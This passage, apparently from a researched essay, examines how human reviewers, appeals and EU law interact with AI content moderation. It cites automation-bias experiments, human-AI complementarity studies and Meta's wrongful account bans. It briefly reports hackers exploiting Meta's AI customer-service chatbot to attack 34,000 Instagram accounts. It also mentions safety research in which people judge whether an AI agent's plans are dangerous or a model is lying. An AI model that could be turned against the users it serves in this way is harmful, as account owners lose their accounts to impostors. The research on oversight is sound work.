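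7. Publish the raw and corrected scores together, and state how many labels there were and who made them. Label a new sample whenever the judge, the policy or the system changes.

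## The people who remain: assisted reviewers, appeals and legal duties

A team measuring a model's errors can hide the model's verdicts from its annotators, but in daily work reviewers often see the verdict before they decide, because the model is supposed to save them time. Whether seeing the verdict improves their decisions depends mostly on what they do when the model is wrong.

### How a suggestion changes a decision

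Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when their own judgement or the evidence points the other way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measured this bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

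Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The gap between right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because part of it comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The researchers also chose the error rate. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

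Professional moderators did better in the one experiment that tested them directly. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags marking the post's target and its hateful words. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and the policy rule saved no time. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts where the explanation was wrong.

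These moderators knew hate speech policy well, and most said they ignored the policy rule or looked at it only when in doubt. The tags also came from a human-labelled dataset, because the best model at the time was too unreliable at producing them. The experiment therefore shows what good explanations can do for experienced staff, but not what a platform would gain from a model's own explanations. The crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* saved no time with a model's suggestions, although they also had to rate the suggestions.

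A written explanation can make wrong advice harder to spot. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When a language model added an explanation, people followed the predictions more often but were no more accurate. In some cases, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

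*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that time pressure also increases reliance on the AI. This matters for moderation because reviewers may have little time; the Snapchat moderators spent an average of 18 seconds on each post. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but can also lead them to ignore its good advice.

A better model may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less attentively, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If moderators react the same way, they will be less likely to catch the errors that remain after a model improves.

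### One suggested answer or arguments for several

How a model presents its suggestion makes a large difference when the model is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and pick the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. In both AI groups, the assistance was correct for one illegal post and pointed to the wrong law for another.

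| Accuracy in choosing the law | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 4.7-point difference in the first row could be chance. If the true difference is that size, the two designs would do equally well when the AI is wrong in about one case in seven. People would do better with the arguments if the AI were wrong more often than that, and with the single suggestion if it were wrong less often. They also took longer with the arguments, a median of 236 seconds against 204 with the single suggestion.

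Choosing the right law did not lead people to favour milder penalties. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments wanted a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion, though the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were ordinary users, not moderators. The interface often contained only weak or placeholder arguments for laws other than the one the AI suggested, whereas a real tool would have to produce decent arguments for every option, including the correct one.

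### Judging before seeing the advice

A platform can also ask the human reviewer for a verdict before showing the model's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which this order reduced reliance on wrong advice, while people who saw the advice first were faster and more confident. Other designs with the same aim show the advice only on request, delay it by 30 seconds, or give the explanation without the recommendation.

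Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI's findings before or after making their own judgment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to commit to a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer than the others. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who resisted it missed chances to correct their own mistakes. But those who saw its findings at the start gained only slightly in accuracy, because they copied its mistakes too.

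Even if the reviewer later changes the verdict, the platform can keep the first answer as an unassisted label for measuring the model's errors.

The largest experiment with this order took place in scientific peer review. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked with ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, to randomly assign about half of its 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private comments pointing out vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, or unprofessional remarks. It was not meant to add criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore the comments.

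Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison leaves out reviews that were chosen for feedback but got none, mostly because they were already good, so it slightly overstates the system's effect. At least 22.4% of all reviews in the feedback group changed, still more than twice the control rate. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, all chosen from reviews whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions.

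Papers with AI feedback on at least one review were accepted 32.3% of the time, against 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not significant. Average scores did not change noticeably either. The system made some reviews clearer without visibly influencing acceptance decisions, as its designers intended. The trial cannot show whether reviewers judged the papers more accurately, since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The often-cited total of 12,222 adopted suggestions is an estimate by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the suggestions.

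### Giving people the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, combined AI assistance with a division of labour. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which careful raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

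If the confidence was 0.62 or lower, people decided instead. This applied to 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People individually | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with AI-selected evidence | 91.3% |

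People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Their advantage of about 11 percentage points on those sentences amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts, or 1.6 percentage points across the whole set.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted people when the AI was right, reaching 84–86% accuracy, but significantly worse when it was wrong. When people saw only search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had misjudged. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

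Evidence no longer helped in a later round, when the raters were more practised and unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could rate the sentences with evidence. In the later round, dividing the work by confidence was 90.3% accurate, still better than the AI alone.

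### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

The result from Google DeepMind is unusual. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the effect was +0.46 when the person was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better.

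Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 mostly newer papers. The average shortfall was −0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. AI agents screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

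These findings mean that when a model is more accurate than a platform's staff, letting staff overrule it on every post will often make decisions less accurate than using the model alone. Human review adds accuracy only on posts where people are better than the model, so the platform has to know which posts those are.

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, a system that always picked the correct answer when either had given it would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60), so people gave a more independent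 second opinion than another model would have.

Much of that independence disappeared when people saw the model's suggestions. In one condition, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a brief reason. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the losses lowered the committees' overall accuracy by about 5.6 points and the gains raised it by 4.8. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, even though the committees caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

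A second method, in which Gemini split each task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, gave a similar result. With either method, people also recognised fewer of the unsafe agent plans in one dataset, 81–85% instead of 90%. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the change.

Software also could not identify the items on which to trust the human answer over the model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for choosing between the two. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources. This is probably because the models' confidence was a poor guide. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Jain and colleagues got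 a more useful signal from 50 runs of a model built for one task.

### What makes an appeal independent

These results matter most for appeals. When a platform has wrongly closed an account, the first verdict is an error, so how often the appeal reviewer agrees with correct verdicts is irrelevant. If the rates measured by Shi and colleagues carried over, reviewers without the model's suggestions would correct about 37 of 100 such errors, and reviewers who saw the suggestions would correct about 21. The tasks differ, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why having a person sign off on appeals isn't enough.

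An independent appeal needs a different decider. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly flags a share p of innocent posts, and the appeal reviewer is equally strict. If φ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that the appeal upholds a wrongful removal is

p + φ(1 − p).

If p is 5% and the errors are unrelated, appeals uphold only 5% of wrongful removals. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured between different models, they uphold 42%. With a correlation of 0.94, measured between repeated verdicts by one small model, they uphold 94%. Sending an appeal back to the same model with the same prompt and evidence therefore rarely overturns a wrongful removal.

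A new reviewer also needs evidence that the first one didn't have. Constantin recounts a case from a July 2026 *New York Times* report in which Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts. Meta cited child exploitation material as the reason. Hackers had seized the accounts, so a second reviewer who looked only at the accounts' posts could have reached the same verdict. Login records or a statement from Rodney could have shown that someone else was in control.

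The user can supply such evidence only if the platform gives specific reasons. A business owner accused of "fraud and deception" cannot rebut the charge without knowing which post, advert or payment the platform means. The appeal reviewer should also explain the new decision, so that the user can see whether anyone considered the evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should correct whatever caused the error. Meta did not do this when it restored copies of the political cartoon but left the image in its bank.

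### Accounts closed by mistake in 2026

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin describes the appeal as automated and the ban as wrongful.

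Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the *Times* intervened. Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that its new language models make more mistakes. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about appeals, because users had no effective way to correct the errors, whichever system made them.

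In a policy dated March 19, 2026, Meta says that people handle high-impact decisions "like making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Hanson's case may have begun before that date. A person may also have confirmed the refusal without the user knowing, or "final" may refer to a later stage that some users never reach. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many account appeals people examined, what those reviewers saw, and how many closures they reversed.

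Employees also say it is getting harder to reach a person. One told the *Guardian* that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to find anybody who can help, particularly with a nuanced case, as Harrison Dupré reported in November. More automated support also carries risks. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. An appeals process has to accept new evidence from real account owners without giving impostors access.

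### What European law requires

European Union law requires human involvement in these appeals. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, has applied in full since February 2024, and three of its articles are directly relevant to model reviewers.

Article 15 requires providers to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must describe the purpose and safeguards of any automated tools and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Online platforms must also report the complaints they received, the median time they took to decide them, and how many decisions they reversed. Small companies are mostly exempt. The largest platforms report twice a year and must break accuracy down by official EU language.

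The article does not specify which reference standard a platform must use. A platform could count a removal as an error only if a user appealed and won. Suppose it wrongly removes 1,000 posts, 100 users appeal and 40 succeed. It would report 40 errors, and making appeals harder would lower the reported error rate. An independent sample of all decisions would give a better estimate and also include harmful posts that the tool missed.

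Article 17 requires a platform to give the affected user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the user supposedly broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. There are exceptions, such as for deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk.

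Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The Act's preamble refers to human review where a platform uses automated tools. Users can also go to court or take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

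The Hansons ran their business from an EU country, so these rules should have protected them. If software alone rejected their appeal, the rejection breached Article 20(6). Meta told them they could not request another review, but that could be true only of Meta's own procedure, since they could still go to the outside body or the courts. The Act gives no such rights to users in the United States.

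Article 20(6) also leaves room for a weak form of human review. If a moderator sees the model's verdict and approves it in a few seconds, the platform can argue that the decision was not fully automated. The article doesn't specify how long the moderator must spend, what evidence they must examine, or whether they should decide before seeing the model's answer. The experiments on automation bias suggest that these details determine how many errors the moderator catches.

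The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first such fine was €120 million, against X. Sekwenz and colleagues cite the platform's misleading blue checkmarks as a ground for the fine, so it set no precedent on automated appeals. In October 2025 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. The finding does not establish a breach, but it concerns the new evidence that an independent appeal needs.

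### What the Oversight Board and EFF ask for

The Oversight Board responded to Meta's March announcement with cautious approval. It said new models could prevent wrongful removals, explain decisions better and find violations on a scale human review alone cannot reach. It also asked for independent oversight, regular audits based on actual performance, and publication of Meta's test results across cultures and conflict zones. The Board's earlier *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* had called for continual evaluation of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk.

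The Board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, announced this access and plans for a report to guide the whole industry. The Board asked the public for comments on how to route cases to people, handle appeals and audit the models. Its access gives it evidence that other outsiders lack, but they can't check its conclusions unless Meta allows it to publish the data. Meta also funds the Board through a trust, so an audit by someone with no financial link to the company would be more credible.

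EFF goes further on appeals. York and McSherry argue that users should be able to add context to an appeal and that human moderators should decide it promptly. They want automated tools to help human moderators, not replace them. Their eight proposed measures include regular bias audits, disclosure of when a platform uses automation, and checks on outside vendors. They also oppose laws that would force platforms to automate. Legislators could force automation unintentionally by setting very short deadlines for removals.

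The main practical objection is scale, and EFF partly accepts it. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026) argues that perfect moderation with swift appeals is impossible at scale, but that powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close. *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a post from the moderation company Checkstep, is by a former Meta employee who worked on the adult nudity team from 2020 to 2022. The team received over a million reported items a day, and the employee concludes that the work had to be automated.

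The seriousness of the objection depends on what people would have to review. People could not review everything. Meta's users post more than a hundred billion times each quarter, and at 18 seconds per post, the speed of the Snapchat moderators, a hundred billion posts would occupy about a million full-time moderators for three months. A million reports a day would take about 630 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. That is expensive for a single policy area, but possible for a company that has employed more than 15,000 reviewers.

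Appeals against account closures deserve more time per case, but there should be far fewer of them. If 100,000 people appealed each month and each case took ten minutes, the platform would need roughly 100 full-time reviewers. The real number could be much higher, because operators of fake accounts can automate their complaints too. The DSA allows platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, provided the platform warns them first.

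A platform could also let a model recommend which account closures to reverse quickly. A person who had not seen the model's verdict would examine every case before refusing an appeal. In the EU, qualified staff would still have to supervise the quick reversals. They could check a sample to see whether the model was letting scammers back in, and spend most of their time on users who would otherwise lose an account for good.
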